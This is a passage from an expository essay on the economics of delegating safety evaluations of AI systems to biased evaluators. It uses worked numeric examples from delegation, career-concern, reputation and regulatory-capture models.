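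In the example, the study costs the evaluator *c* = 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it saves the regulator. If the regulator had to compensate the evaluator for this cost, it would do better to let a neutral evaluator release the system unexamined. Bias is easier to justify when evaluators feel only part of the harm from a wrong decision, which is surely the normal case. Suppose they feel a quarter of it. The neutral evaluator then studies only if *c* is at most 0.05, so it skips a study that costs 0.08 and would save the regulator 0.2. An evaluator who counts wrongful releases double studies if *c* is at most 0.1, so it carries out that study.

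### When the study can be wrong

If the study is perfect, even an extremely biased evaluator decides correctly after seeing the result. If the study is right only 90% of the time, whether or not the system is safe, a regulator that followed its result would lose 0.1, half of what it would lose by releasing every system.

| Weight on a wrongful release | Decision without a study | Highest *c* at which it does a perfect study | Highest *c* at which it does a 90% study |
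|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | Release | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Release | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Either | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | Refuse | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 20 | Refuse | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 40 | Refuse | 0.80 | Never |

The last column rises up to a weight of 4 and then falls. At first, more bias makes being uninformed worse for the evaluator. Beyond 4, an uninformed evaluator would rather refuse every system, and the study becomes less useful to it as the weight grows because it trusts a "safe" result less. A "safe" result still leaves a 2.7% chance that the system is unsafe. At a weight of 40, that chance is enough to make the evaluator refuse anyway, so it would ignore the study even if somebody else did it for free. The regulator then loses 0.8, four times what it would lose by releasing every system without asking anyone.

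*Confidence and Organizations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about evaluators who misjudge how good their own information is. Delegation benefits the principal only if the evaluator puts enough weight on what it finds. The principal should therefore never delegate to an extremely underconfident evaluator who is also biased on average, but delegating to an extremely overconfident one can make sense.

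### Forbidding the safe compromise

When the decision is a point on a scale, an evaluator that has learned nothing can conceal this by choosing a point near the middle. In the running example, with *b* = 0.1, it would choose 0.6, and nobody could distinguish that from an informed choice.

Ball and Gao work out the best delegation set for this situation. The evaluator chooses its effort, which equals the probability that it learns *t*; otherwise it learns nothing. The regulator sees neither the effort nor the result. When the bias is small, the best set has a cap, as before, and a gap around the decision that an uninformed evaluator would prefer.

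Suppose the regulator keeps the cap at 0.9 and forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7. An evaluator who has learned nothing is now indifferent between the two edges of the gap. By raising the upper edge slightly, the regulator can make it choose 0.5, which is what the regulator would have chosen itself. The evaluator's gain from learning *t* rises from 0.081 to 0.090, so it tries harder to learn it. But when the evaluator does learn *t*, the regulator's loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0093, because the gap sometimes rules out the decision the evaluator wants. Ball and Gao also find that the cap should be somewhat higher than for an evaluator who already knows *t*, because more freedom at the top makes learning *t* more valuable to the evaluator.

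In the running example, the best set always has a gap if the bias is at most 1/4. If the bias is above about 0.36, the best set is usually a range with a cap low enough to exclude the decision the evaluator would prefer if it learned nothing. But if the cost of learning is very high, the best set can instead be a range plus a single decision that both sides consider too strict. The evaluator chooses that decision only when it learns that *t* is very high. For a bias between 1/4 and about 0.36, the form of the best set depends on the cost of learning.

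Courts use this kind of gap with juries, though for a different reason. Anesi and Seidmann describe the worry that jurors who are unsure about a murder charge will compromise by convicting on a lesser one. Judges tell jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

#### Why a little bias can beat none

With an unbiased evaluator, a gap hurts the regulator too. Both would choose 0.5 in ignorance, so banning 0.5 punishes both. Let *e*₀ be the effort of an unbiased evaluator who is free to choose anything, and *c*(*e*) the cost of effort. Open a small gap that reaches a distance *h* on either side of 0.5. If the evaluator learns nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *e*₀, the regulator loses *h*² more. But the evaluator also gains about *h*² more by learning, so it raises its effort by *h*²/*c*″(*e*₀), and each unit of effort is worth *c*′(*e*₀)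 to the regulator. The gap therefore pays if

*c*′(*e*₀)/*c*″(*e*₀) > 1 − *e*₀.

Ball and Gao prove that if this condition holds and the state is distributed symmetrically, the regulator prefers an evaluator with some small bias to one with none. For the cost function in their main example, the condition is that a free, unbiased evaluator would learn *t* more than about 63% of the time.

When the cost in that function is set so that the free, unbiased evaluator learns *t* 76% of the time, the regulator's loss is 0.0196. If the regulator forbids decisions between 0.4 and 0.6, the evaluator learns *t* 80% of the time and the loss falls to 0.0192. Replacing this evaluator with one whose bias is 0.02, and moving the whole delegation set up by 0.02, reduces the loss to 0.0188. The new evaluator has exactly the same incentive to work. When it learns nothing, it chooses 0.42 instead of 0.40, which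 is closer to what the regulator wants. When it learns *t*, its decision is off by a further 0.02, but this adds almost nothing to the loss.

So the ally principle fails here, but only slightly. In the running example with this cost function, the regulator's preferred bias never exceeds about 0.045. Choosing an evaluator with that bias instead of an unbiased one reduces the regulator's loss by at most about 0.0007, or about 1% of what the regulator loses by deciding alone. This is about the loss that a bias of 0.027 would cause if the evaluator already knew *t*. A regulator would have to measure bias very precisely to obtain this gain.

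### An evaluator who is less sure

The gains can be much larger when the evaluator decides what to look for. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies an evaluator who has the same values as the principal but starts with a different opinion about which action is right. The evaluator can design any investigation and bears the full cost, which depends on how much uncertainty the investigation removes.

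Someone who already thinks the system is safe will not pay much to hear otherwise. It will design a study that rarely delays a safe system and will let many unsafe ones through, a habit that Ilinov and colleagues call confirmatory learning in a revised version of the paper. The principal would like it to be less sure. Yet a principal who itself thinks the system is probably safe also wants the evaluator to lean the same way, because errors about safe systems will be the more common ones. If the principal gives probability *p* to the system's being safe, the best evaluator gives it

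*p*\* = √*p* / (√*p* + √(1 − *p*)).

The evaluator's odds should be the square root of the principal's. A regulator who thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the system is safe (*p* = 0.8) should pick an evaluator who thinks they are 2 to 1 (*p*\* = 2/3). Counting a wrongful release double, as in the first example, also turns odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1.

The table applies their formulas to that regulator, with a moderately costly investigation (λ = 0.62, where λ is their cost parameter).

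| Evaluator's starting belief that the system is safe | Unsafe systems it refuses | Safe systems it releases | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the same as the regulator's) | 21% | 99% | 0.167 |
| 2/3 | 63% | 94% | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 0.167 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 73% | 0.236 |
| No evaluator, release everything | 0% | 100% | 0.200 |

The like-minded evaluator catches only about a fifth of the unsafe systems. The evaluator who starts at 2/3 catches three times as many and cuts the regulator's loss by a quarter. The evaluator who starts at 0.4 investigates seriously and catches nine in ten, but leaves the regulator worse off than having no evaluator at all. A regulator who judged this evaluator by the length of its reports would still be pleased with it.

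The formula for *p*\* does not contain λ, so the regulator does not need to know how costly the investigation is. This depends on the particular way the model measures cost. Ilinov and colleagues also show that a principal can get the same result from an evaluator who shares its opinion but has a suitable preference for one of the actions. Forbidding some actions adds nothing in their model, whereas Ball and Gao's gap is useful because their actions lie on a scale, so the principal can forbid a compromise. In a choice between release and refusal, the regulator could only forbid release, which would also prevent the evaluator from releasing safe systems.

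### Friendly or hostile to the developer

So far the evaluator has cared about errors, but many officials care about the people they deal with. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, Prendergast (2007) argues that officials should be biased for or against their clients, depending on whether the clients gain from accurate decisions.

Heart patients want surgery only if they need it. A doctor who cares about them will work hard at the diagnosis, so the hospital should hire the most devoted doctor it can find. Tax cheats, by contrast, want to avoid an audit at least as much as honest taxpayers do. Accuracy hurts them, so an inspector who sympathised with taxpayers would have little reason to look closely.

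A developer who wants its system released whether or not it is safe is more like the taxpayer. Appeals strengthen the comparison, because developers appeal against wrongful refusals but not wrongful releases. Suppose that safe and unsafe systems are equally common, that release is worth 1 to the developer either way, that appeals reverse half of all wrongful refusals, and that the regulator catches a tenth of wrongful releases by itself. The developer then gains only 0.5 when the evaluator avoids a wrongful refusal, because an appeal would have reversed half of these anyway, and loses 0.9 when the evaluator avoids a wrongful release. Developers are therefore better off with a careless evaluator, and the evaluator with the most reason to be careful is one who doesn't wish them well.

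Prendergast discussed the evidence in an earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004). In a 1964 survey, 83% of social workers named service to clients as an important goal, while only 9% named obligations to taxpayers or help to the general public. Studies of the police describe officers as suspicious and cynical about people. This evidence fits the theory, but it doesn't show that hostile officers investigate more carefully, and it also fits the simpler explanation that each job attracts or produces a certain temperament.

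The theory's predictions about recruitment are more troubling. If applicants know their own bias and the principal doesn't, the job attracts both the people the principal most wants and those it least wants. Someone who strongly disagrees with a policy may accept low pay for the chance to obstruct it. A regulator that advertises for stern evaluators should expect some applicants who think the evaluations are a mistake, and people with moderate views may not apply.

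### Two advocates instead of one judge

A regulator can also hire two evaluators with opposite biases. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why, when rewards depend only on the decision, this can be cheaper than hiring one impartial investigator.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. There may be evidence for stricter conditions and, separately, evidence for looser ones. Each search costs 1 and finds something 40% of the time. If only one side finds evidence, the regulator moves in that direction. If both do or neither does, it keeps the standard conditions.

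Suppose one investigator does both searches and earns a reward whenever the conditions change. If it first finds evidence for strictness, a second search can only cancel that evidence and lose the reward. Before it starts, its chance of the reward is 40% with one search and 48% with two, so the reward must be at least 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile. The regulator then pays 6 on average for work that costs 2. With two advocates, each earns a reward only when the decision goes its way, which has a 24% chance. A reward of about 4.2 is therefore enough, and the regulator pays 2 on average in total.

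*Partisan Advocates* extends the result to contracts that reward the information itself, where partisans also cost less than impartial experts. The saving depends on having an advocate on each side. A single advocate will look for only one kind of evidence, so the regulator can't infer anything from the advocate's silence about the other kind.

A reviewer can also restrain a biased evaluator. Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, use this to explain why American presidents appoint agency heads with more extreme views than their own and then have a closer ally check the agencies' decisions. The agency heads shirk less because they care more, and the review removes some of the bias from their decisions. Bubb and Warren conclude that the two practices support each other, because a president with a good reviewer can appoint a more extreme agency head.

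### What the regulator has to know

All of these results require the regulator to know the evaluator's bias, and most of them also require it to know what a study costs the evaluator. If the study that is right 90% of the time costs 0.4, any evaluator with a weight on wrongful releases between about 2.7 and 16 will do it. That range is wide, but missing it on the high side is worse. An evaluator whose weight is too low releases everything and the regulator loses 0.2, as it would have done alone, while one whose weight is too high refuses everything and the regulator loses 0.8. A regulator in doubt should therefore choose the milder bias. If the study really costs 0.7, no evaluator will do it at any weight, and a regulator who keeps looking for a sterner one will only make things worse.

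An evaluator may also fail to investigate, whatever its bias, because the result could affect its career. Offsetting lobbying may be another reason to choose a stricter evaluator, but the regulator should work out that case separately because it calls for a different amount of bias.

The regulator should also be careful about giving such an evaluator other work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires a demanding condition, even when the agent shares the principal's goals. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, the principal must come to expect the same. An evaluator chosen for being less sure than the regulator does not meet this condition.

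The right bias also depends on how risky systems usually are. Suppose the regulator appoints the evaluator that counts wrongful releases double, and the next generation of systems is safe only 20% of the time. Without a study, both this evaluator and the neutral one would refuse. The neutral evaluator still does the 90% study if it costs up to 0.10. The strict one does it only if it costs up to 0.02, because a "safe" result is barely enough to persuade it to release. To get these systems studied at higher costs, the regulator would need an evaluator that gives more weight to wrongful refusals.

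## Working out which way career stakes push the evaluator

An evaluator's career depends on what other people believe about the evaluator. To predict how this will affect a decision, the regulator should ask who will judge the evaluator and what those people will see. A future employer may know only that the evaluator released a system. Other specialists may read its whole report, and the public may hear nothing unless something goes wrong. Depending on the audience, the same evaluator can have reason to be too strict, to be too lenient or not to test at all.

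In the running example, suppose the evaluator's reputation gains 0.2 for every unit of strictness, whatever the state. The evaluator then minimises (*y* − *t* − *b*)² − 0.2*y*, so it chooses *y* = *t* + *b* + 0.1. The regulator can treat this as a bias that is 0.1 larger and lower the cap to match. Career stakes do more harm when they lead the evaluator to make the same decision whatever it finds, because no cap can recover information that the evaluator ignored or never gathered.

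### When a career makes the evaluator work

Career stakes work in the principal's favour in the basic model of Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 1999). Nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's ability. Each year's result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see only the result, and next year they pay what they think the agent's ability is worth.

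If ability and luck vary equally, employers attribute half of any surprise in the first result to ability. An extra unit of effort therefore raises next year's pay by 0.5, and the agent works until the burden of a further unit would outweigh that raise. Employers expect this effort and subtract it from the result, so it doesn't make the agent look more able. The agent still has to work, because a result below expectations would look like low ability. The incentive weakens as employers learn more about the agent's ability. After nine years, they attribute only one eleventh of a new surprise to ability, if ability itself does not change. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics but left the results qualitatively the same.

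An evaluator would be in this position if everybody later learned the right conditions for each system and employers wanted the evaluator who had come closest. Career stakes therefore help the principal when results become visible and the audience wants accuracy and uses the results to infer ability. Holmström concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how closely the agent's gain in reputation matches the firm's financial gain.

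Even when results are visible, an evaluator may prefer not to have its ability tested. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) studies an expert who can say "do it" or "do it only if this condition holds". The condition helps only if the expert is competent, so including it tests the expert's competence.

Suppose the evaluator is competent with probability 0.5, plain advice to release is right half the time, and conditional advice is right 70% of the time. The regulator's belief that the evaluator is competent rises to 64% after correct conditional advice and falls to 17% after a mistake. Plain advice leaves it at 50%, right or wrong. If the regulator reappoints any evaluator it considers at least 50% likely to be competent, an evaluator that gives plain advice always keeps its job, while one that gives conditional advice loses it 30% of the time. An evaluator that values being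 right at 1 will therefore give conditional advice only if keeping the job is worth at most 2/3 to it.

The regulator can fix this by changing the standard for reappointment. If it keeps every evaluator it rates above 15%, an evaluator no longer loses its job over a single mistake. If it requires 60%, an evaluator can keep its job only by giving conditional advice and being right.

### When people see the decision but not the result

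The regulator must often decide whether to reappoint an evaluator before anyone knows how its decisions turned out. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models this situation with an official who chooses between two actions and knows which is right. The voters know only which action is more likely to be right, and this is the popular action. They are also unsure whether the official shares their interests.

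An official who values staying in office more than making the decision they prefer will choose the popular action regardless of what they know. Voters keep officials who do this and replace those who don't. The direction in which career stakes push an evaluator therefore depends on which action is popular. An evaluator will be too strict if the public judges it soon after an accident, and too lenient if the public judges it during a wave of enthusiasm for a new technology.

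The outcome changes if voters may learn before the next election whether the decision was right. Let δ be the value of staying in office, relative to the value of making the preferred decision once, and let *q* be the chance that voters learn this in time. Officials can keep choosing the popular action every time only if δ(1 − 2*q*) is at least 1. An equilibrium in which every official makes the right decision, even those who do not share the voters' interests, requires δ*q* to be at least 1.

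| Value of keeping the job (δ) | Always choosing the popular action is possible if *q* is at most | Always choosing the right action is possible if *q* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 45% | 10% |

An evaluator that badly wants to keep its job can thus behave very well or very badly. At δ = 5 and *q* = 30%, both equilibria exist, and which one occurs depends on what everyone expects. When *q* is above 50%, always choosing the popular action is never an equilibrium. If a regulator can delay the reappointment decision until more results are in, doing so raises *q* and may do more good than changing how much the job is worth.

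Career stakes also weaken the incentive to investigate. Suppose the popular action is right 70% of the time and making the right decision is worth 1 to the official. An official whose job is safe will spend effort worth up to 0.3 to learn which action is right. If acting on an unpopular finding would make the official lose a future career worth 0.5, the finding is worth half as much, and the official will spend no more than 0.15. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who do not face re-election should make technical decisions, especially when information is hard to get and results are slow to appear.

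There is also evidence that officials respond to their audience. Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne found that people file more employment-discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election, and Besley and Stephen Coate found lower retail electricity prices in states that elect their regulators. Pandering could produce both patterns, but elected regulators might also set lower prices because they serve consumers better. The evidence therefore does not show that their decisions are worse.

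### When only one kind of mistake leaves a record

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) shows that an adviser becomes too cautious when outsiders see its failed recommendations but not its mistaken refusals, even if it shares the organisation's goals exactly and is not especially risk-averse.

In one example of the model, the evaluator's confidence that a system is sound is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The regulator wants the evaluator to recommend release whenever its confidence is above 0.6. Outsiders initially give the evaluator a 50% chance of being highly able. A successful release raises this to 57% and a failed one lowers it to 33%, while a refusal leaves it at 50% because nobody learns anything.

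An evaluator with a confidence of exactly 0.6 expects its reputation to be 47.6% after recommending release, so it does better to refuse. Outsiders cannot see its confidence, so they judge its failures by the average confidence behind a recommendation, 0.7. This makes them harsher on the evaluator than they would be if they knew how doubtful the case was.

The regulator could offset the loss with a bonus for successful releases or with protection after failed ones. In this example, the bonus costs 56% more than protection because most of it goes to evaluators who were confident enough to recommend release anyway. Protection goes disproportionately to the doubtful cases, which fail more often. It need not be a payment, since a promise not to dismiss or demote someone over a decision that was reasonable at the time has the same effect. Lukyanov and colleagues find that the organisation should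 never remove all the excess caution, since the last small part does almost no harm but still costs money to remove.

The kind of mistake that leaves a record varies from case to case. If developers appeal against refusals, wrongful refusals become visible too. If a released system does harm that nobody can trace to it, wrongful releases may stay hidden, and career stakes may then push the evaluator towards leniency.

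### When a recommendation is itself a sign of ability

Some findings make an evaluator look more expert than other findings do. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives an example that is easily adapted to evaluation, in which half of all systems are dangerous and half of all evaluators are good. A good evaluator always recognises a dangerous system, but its tests of a safe one are right only half the time. A bad evaluator's tests are right half the time for both kinds of system.

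A test result of "dangerous" is then a sign of ability, because it comes from a good evaluator 60% of the time, while "safe" comes from one only 33% of the time. If outsiders see only the recommendation, every evaluator wants to say "dangerous". In this example, that holds even if outsiders later learn whether the system was dangerous. An evaluator that called a dangerous system safe must be bad, while one that called a safe system dangerous is equally likely to be good or bad. Since every evaluator has reason to say "dangerous", recommendations no longer carry information, and the regulator is right only half the time.

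Suppose instead that outsiders learn whether the evaluator was right but not what it recommended. The evaluator now does best by following its tests, and the decision is right five times in eight. Outsiders also learn something about its ability, which they could not do when they saw the recommendation, because every evaluator then gave the same answer.

This result requires one finding to be a much better sign of ability than the other. If good evaluators also recognised safe systems at least 75% of the time, they could report honestly even if everything were public. Prat also shows that the principal can safely be more open about recommendations when people are more likely to learn the consequences, because only the fear of being visibly wrong deters an evaluator from giving the impressive answer.

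A regulator can rarely hide whether a system was released, but it can keep an evaluator's preliminary views private until results arrive. Prat notes that all of the roughly thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. He also mentions a study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues suggesting that pension funds, whose clients question managers about their strategy, do worse than mutual funds, whose clients mostly look at returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

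### When people are looking for bias

So far, the audience has mostly wanted to know how able the evaluator is, but it may care more about whose side the evaluator is on. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) studies an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but may still lie to avoid looking biased.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is honest and a 50% chance that it secretly favours the developer and calls every system safe. An honest evaluator's tests are right 75% of the time. If they indicate that a system is safe and the evaluator says so, the regulator's belief that the evaluator is honest falls to 20% if the system turns out to be dangerous, and to 43% even if the system turns out to be safe, because a biased evaluator would have said the same. If the evaluator says "dangerous", the belief rises to 100%, even if the system turns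 out to be safe, because only an honest evaluator would say that.

Career stakes always push the evaluator away from the bias people suspect it of. An evaluator that people suspect of favouring developers will be too strict, and one they suspect of exaggerating danger will be too lenient.

In Morris's model, an evaluator with no vanity or ambition may still protect its reputation so that the regulator will believe its later advice. With these numbers, that motive alone leaves the evaluator honest unless the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. A long series of later decisions could easily matter that much, and a hope of promotion would add to the temptation. Morris proves that if the future matters enough, the evaluator's present advice conveys no information.

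Concern for reputation also has benefits. A biased evaluator may give more honest advice now so that the regulator will trust it later, and the regulator may learn which kind of evaluator it has. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2016), in *Optimal Delegation of Sequential Decisions*, find that a principal can exploit the first effect by delegating minor decisions before important ones, because a biased agent then behaves well at first to keep the principal's trust. In their model, however, the principal has the information and the agent needs it, so the result applies to evaluators only by analogy.

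Evidence that others can check largely solves Morris's problem. If the evaluator can later prove what its tests found, its concern for reputation can support honesty instead of undermining it. Not knowing which way the evaluator might be biased can also help, since neither finding is then suspect in itself. Morris warns that this second remedy works neatly only when there are two possible findings. With a wider range, honest evaluators would shift their reports towards the middle to avoid looking biased in either direction.

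### Removing an option that nobody chooses

An evaluator with a reputation to protect may choose a moderate decision without investigating. *Constraining to Motivate* (Liu, 2021) proposes limiting the evaluator's options so that the moderate decision is no longer safe for its career.

Liu's model of officials choosing reforms can also describe an evaluator deciding how far to tighten release conditions. The right change is 0 (the status quo), 1 (a moderate tightening) or *r* (a drastic one). The status quo and the drastic change are each right with probability *p*, and the moderate change is right otherwise. The evaluator can pay *k* to find out which is right.

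The evaluator is one of two types, and the regulator does not know which. A congruent evaluator shares the regulator's loss, the squared distance between the change it makes and the right one. A noncongruent evaluator always wants as little change as possible and never investigates. Both types gain *R* if the regulator retains them.

The regulator first announces which options are open. It then sees the evaluator's choice, but not whether the evaluator investigated or what the right choice was, and either retains the evaluator or replaces it with another drawn at random. The regulator cannot commit to a retention rule, so it retains the evaluator only if, given the choice, the evaluator seems at least as likely to be congruent as a replacement.

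Let *r* = 3, *p* = 0.2 and *R* = 2. An evaluator that does not investigate and chooses 1 has an average loss of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.0. With no career stakes, a congruent evaluator would avoid this entire loss by investigating, so it would investigate at any cost up to 1.0.

When the evaluator has career stakes and all three options are open, the regulator takes the status quo as a sign of a noncongruent evaluator and replaces anyone who picks it. A congruent evaluator that discovers the status quo is right will therefore choose option 1, accepting a loss of 1 to keep a job worth 2. Investigating helps only when the drastic change is right, and is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the congruent evaluator does not investigate if *k* is 0.9. Both types then choose option 1, and the regulator keeps both.

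The regulator would like to replace evaluators who choose 1 without investigating, but it cannot credibly threaten to do so while the status quo is available. If it replaced everyone who chose 1, noncongruent evaluators would have no reason to accept any change and would switch to 0. Only congruent evaluators would then choose 1, and the regulator would want to keep them.

If the status quo, which nobody was choosing, is removed, a noncongruent evaluator chooses 1, the smallest change it can make, even though it will lose its job. A congruent evaluator that investigates chooses 3 when the drastic change is right and 1 otherwise. If half of all evaluators are congruent, there is only a 44% chance that one choosing 1 is congruent, so the regulator has good reason to replace it. An evaluator that chooses 3 must be congruent, so the regulator retains it.

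Investigation now has two benefits when the drastic change is right: the evaluator avoids a loss of 4 and keeps a job worth 2. Investigation is therefore worth 0.2 × (4 + 2) = 1.2. The evaluator could also try to keep its job by choosing 3 without investigating, but it would do even worse because drastic changes are so often wrong. The congruent evaluator therefore investigates, since the benefit of 1.2 exceeds the cost of 0.9.

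| Arrangement | Highest *k* at which a congruent evaluator investigates | Regulator's average loss at *k* = 0.9, if half of evaluators are congruent |
|---|---|---|
| All options open | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All options open, no career stakes | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Status quo removed | 1.2 | 0.6 if congruent evaluators investigate, 1.0 if they do not |
| Moderate change removed | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Drastic change removed | Never | 1.0 |

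Removing the status quo does not guarantee an investigation, because there is also an uninformed equilibrium in which both types choose 1 and the regulator retains them. If everybody expects this, the regulator learns nothing about the evaluator's type from a choice of 1 and has no reason to replace anyone. The regulator is then no worse off than with all options open. To avoid this equilibrium, it should make clear from the start that it expects some drastic changes and will not treat a moderate one as a safe choice.

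The second row of the table shows why removing career stakes can be a poor remedy. Congruent evaluators investigate and choose correctly, but noncongruent ones have no reason to hide their preferences, so they always keep the status quo. With these numbers, and leaving aside the value of finding out who is congruent, delegating to an evaluator without career stakes is better than removing the status quo only if more than 87.5% of evaluators are congruent.

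Removing the moderate change gives the strongest incentive to investigate but makes decisions worse, because that change is right 60% of the time. Like the gap in Ball and Gao's delegation set, this removal makes staying uninformed less attractive by ruling out a compromise. Removing the status quo leaves the compromise available and instead affects the incentive by changing what the regulator infers from it.

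Liu's example from practice is China's "experimental points", where local officials had to carry out reforms rather than keep the status quo. Successful officials often won promotion, which fits the model, though Liu acknowledges that geography, investment and central support also mattered. In theory, forbidding the status quo does more harm than the investigation does good when the status quo is often right. When there are more than three options, evaluators may also choose changes slightly larger than the right one to look congruent, which may leave the regulator worse off than before.

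### Choosing who judges the evaluator

The regulator may also have someone else, such as a review panel, judge the evaluator's work. *Biased Performance Evaluation in a Model of Career Concerns* (Stepanov, 2015) shows that the regulator can gain from a judge that is harder on the evaluator than the regulator would be.

As in Holmström's model, performance is the sum of ability and effort. The judge sees the evaluator's performance and advises the regulator whether to retain the evaluator. Effort matters most to an evaluator's chances of being retained when the standard is close to the most common level of ability. If the standard is much lower, nearly everyone will pass anyway, and if it is much higher, nearly everyone will fail.

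Suppose ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeping the job is worth 1 to the evaluator, and effort *e* reduces the evaluator's payoff by *e*²/2. Good evaluators are hard to replace, so the regulator would retain anyone with ability above −1. An impartial judge would apply this standard, and effort would be 0.24. If the regulator gives equal weight to present performance and future ability, its best judge applies a standard of −0.5, which raises effort to 0.35. But the regulator then loses the 15% of evaluators with ability between −1 and −0.5, whom it would have preferred to keep.

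The judge must not be too hostile to the evaluator, because the regulator will follow the judge's advice only if the evaluators the judge fails are, on average, worse than a replacement. If the judge's standard is above about −0.3, they are not, so the regulator would ignore the judge and the evaluator would have no reason to work. If evaluators are easy to replace, the regulator's own standard is likely to be so high that it discourages the evaluator from working, and the best judge is one that favours the evaluator.

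## Lobbying with payments and job offers

A developer lobbies an evaluator by offering something, such as money or a job, that depends on the evaluator's decision and adds to their existing career stakes. A threat works in much the same way, except that the evaluator gives in to avoid a loss. The offer's influence on the decision depends largely on whether the developer has to hide the offer and whether the evaluator can trust the developer to keep its promise.

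### Hidden payments

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in a system and could keep quiet about it. A favourable verdict is worth 100 to the developer. Hidden payments are wasteful, because the money has to pass through intermediaries or take the form of favours that cost more than they are worth to the evaluator. Only 30 of the 100 can therefore reach the evaluator. If it lies, there is a 5% chance of exposure, which would end its career. It stays honest only if

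0.05 × career loss ≥ 30,

so its career has to be worth at least 600, six times what the verdict is worth to the developer.

The economist Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion follows this logic. In it, a supervisor and the party it supervises can secretly agree to hide information from the principal. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulatory agencies in 1991. In their model, the principal responds by reducing what the interested party has at stake. If the verdict decides only whether the developer can release the system now or after three more months of tests, a favorable verdict may be worth 20 to the developer instead of 100. Only 6 of that can then reach the evaluator, and a career worth 120 is enough to keep the evaluator honest. The regulator can also make exposure more likely. At a 15% chance of exposure, a career worth 200 is enough even when the full 100 is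 at stake.

The principal can also reward the evaluator for revealing information that hurts the firm. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) trace this remedy to Tirole's article. With a career worth 200 and a 5% chance of exposure, an evaluator who lies loses 10 on average, so a reward of 20 for each proven problem makes up the difference. If one system in five has such a problem, the regulator pays 4 per system on average. This works only if the evaluator has to prove the problem. Otherwise it could invent problems to earn the reward, or demand money from the developer for not inventing them.

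De Chiara and Schwarz also find that the principal may prefer an evaluator who is worse at detecting problems. The developer then has less reason to buy the evaluator's silence, and the regulator can spend less on keeping the evaluator honest.

#### When the evaluator fears looking corrupt

An evaluator that takes no money may still worry about looking bribed, much as Morris's honest adviser worries about looking biased. Erik Durbin and Ganesh Iyer studied this worry in *Corruptible Advice* (2009), where a third party can secretly pay an adviser who wants a reputation for being incorruptible. They found that payments can sometimes lead the adviser to give honest advice when it otherwise would not.

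An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Half of all systems are safe. Half of all evaluators are corrupt and call every system safe. The other half are clean. They value a correct report at 1 and would value the regulator's complete confidence in their integrity at 2.4. If clean evaluators report honestly, the regulator believes that an evaluator that says "safe" has a one-in-three chance of being clean, and is certain that one that says "dangerous" is clean. A clean evaluator that calls a safe system dangerous therefore gains 1.6 in reputation and loses only 1. As a result, every clean evaluator says "dangerous" and every corrupt one says "safe", whether or not the system is safe.

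Suppose the developer offers the clean evaluators something they value at between 0.6 and 2.6 for saying "safe". This is enough to offset their fear of looking corrupt when the system is safe, but too little to make them lie when it is dangerous, so they can report honestly again.

This does not justify allowing bribes, because the developer chooses the amount and would pay more than 2.6 to release a dangerous system. Corrupt evaluators also cause the problem in the first place, since without them nobody would be suspicious of an evaluator who says "safe".

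### Open offers tied to the decision

A developer can make some payments lawfully and openly, such as research funding or contracts for an evaluator, or contributions to a politician's campaign. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston described a model in which each interested party announces how much it will pay for each possible decision. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman used the same approach in *Protection for Sale* (1994) to explain how industries influence tariffs.

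In the running example, suppose the evaluator is neutral (*b* = 0), *t* is 0.6 and the developer knows this. The developer wants 0.3. Let *s* be the weight of the developer's interest, which is the most it would pay to reduce its loss by one unit, divided by the least the evaluator would accept to increase its own loss by one unit. With *s* = 1, the two can bargain as follows.

| Decision *y* | Least the evaluator would accept | Most the developer would pay | Gain left to share |
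|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.045 |
| 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |

They settle on 0.45, where the gain is largest. At any other decision, the developer could offer a different payment that left both of them better off. The outcome therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs, which here means minimising

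(*y* − *t* − *b*)² + *s*(*y* − *t* + *g*)².

The solution is *y* = *t* + (*b* − *sg*)/(1 + *s*), so a neutral evaluator sets

*y* = *t* − *sg*/(1 + *s*).

The regulator's interests count only to the extent that the evaluator shares them. Rules that make payments more wasteful reduce *s*. If only 30% of each payment reaches the evaluator, *s* is 30% of what it would be if the full payment did.

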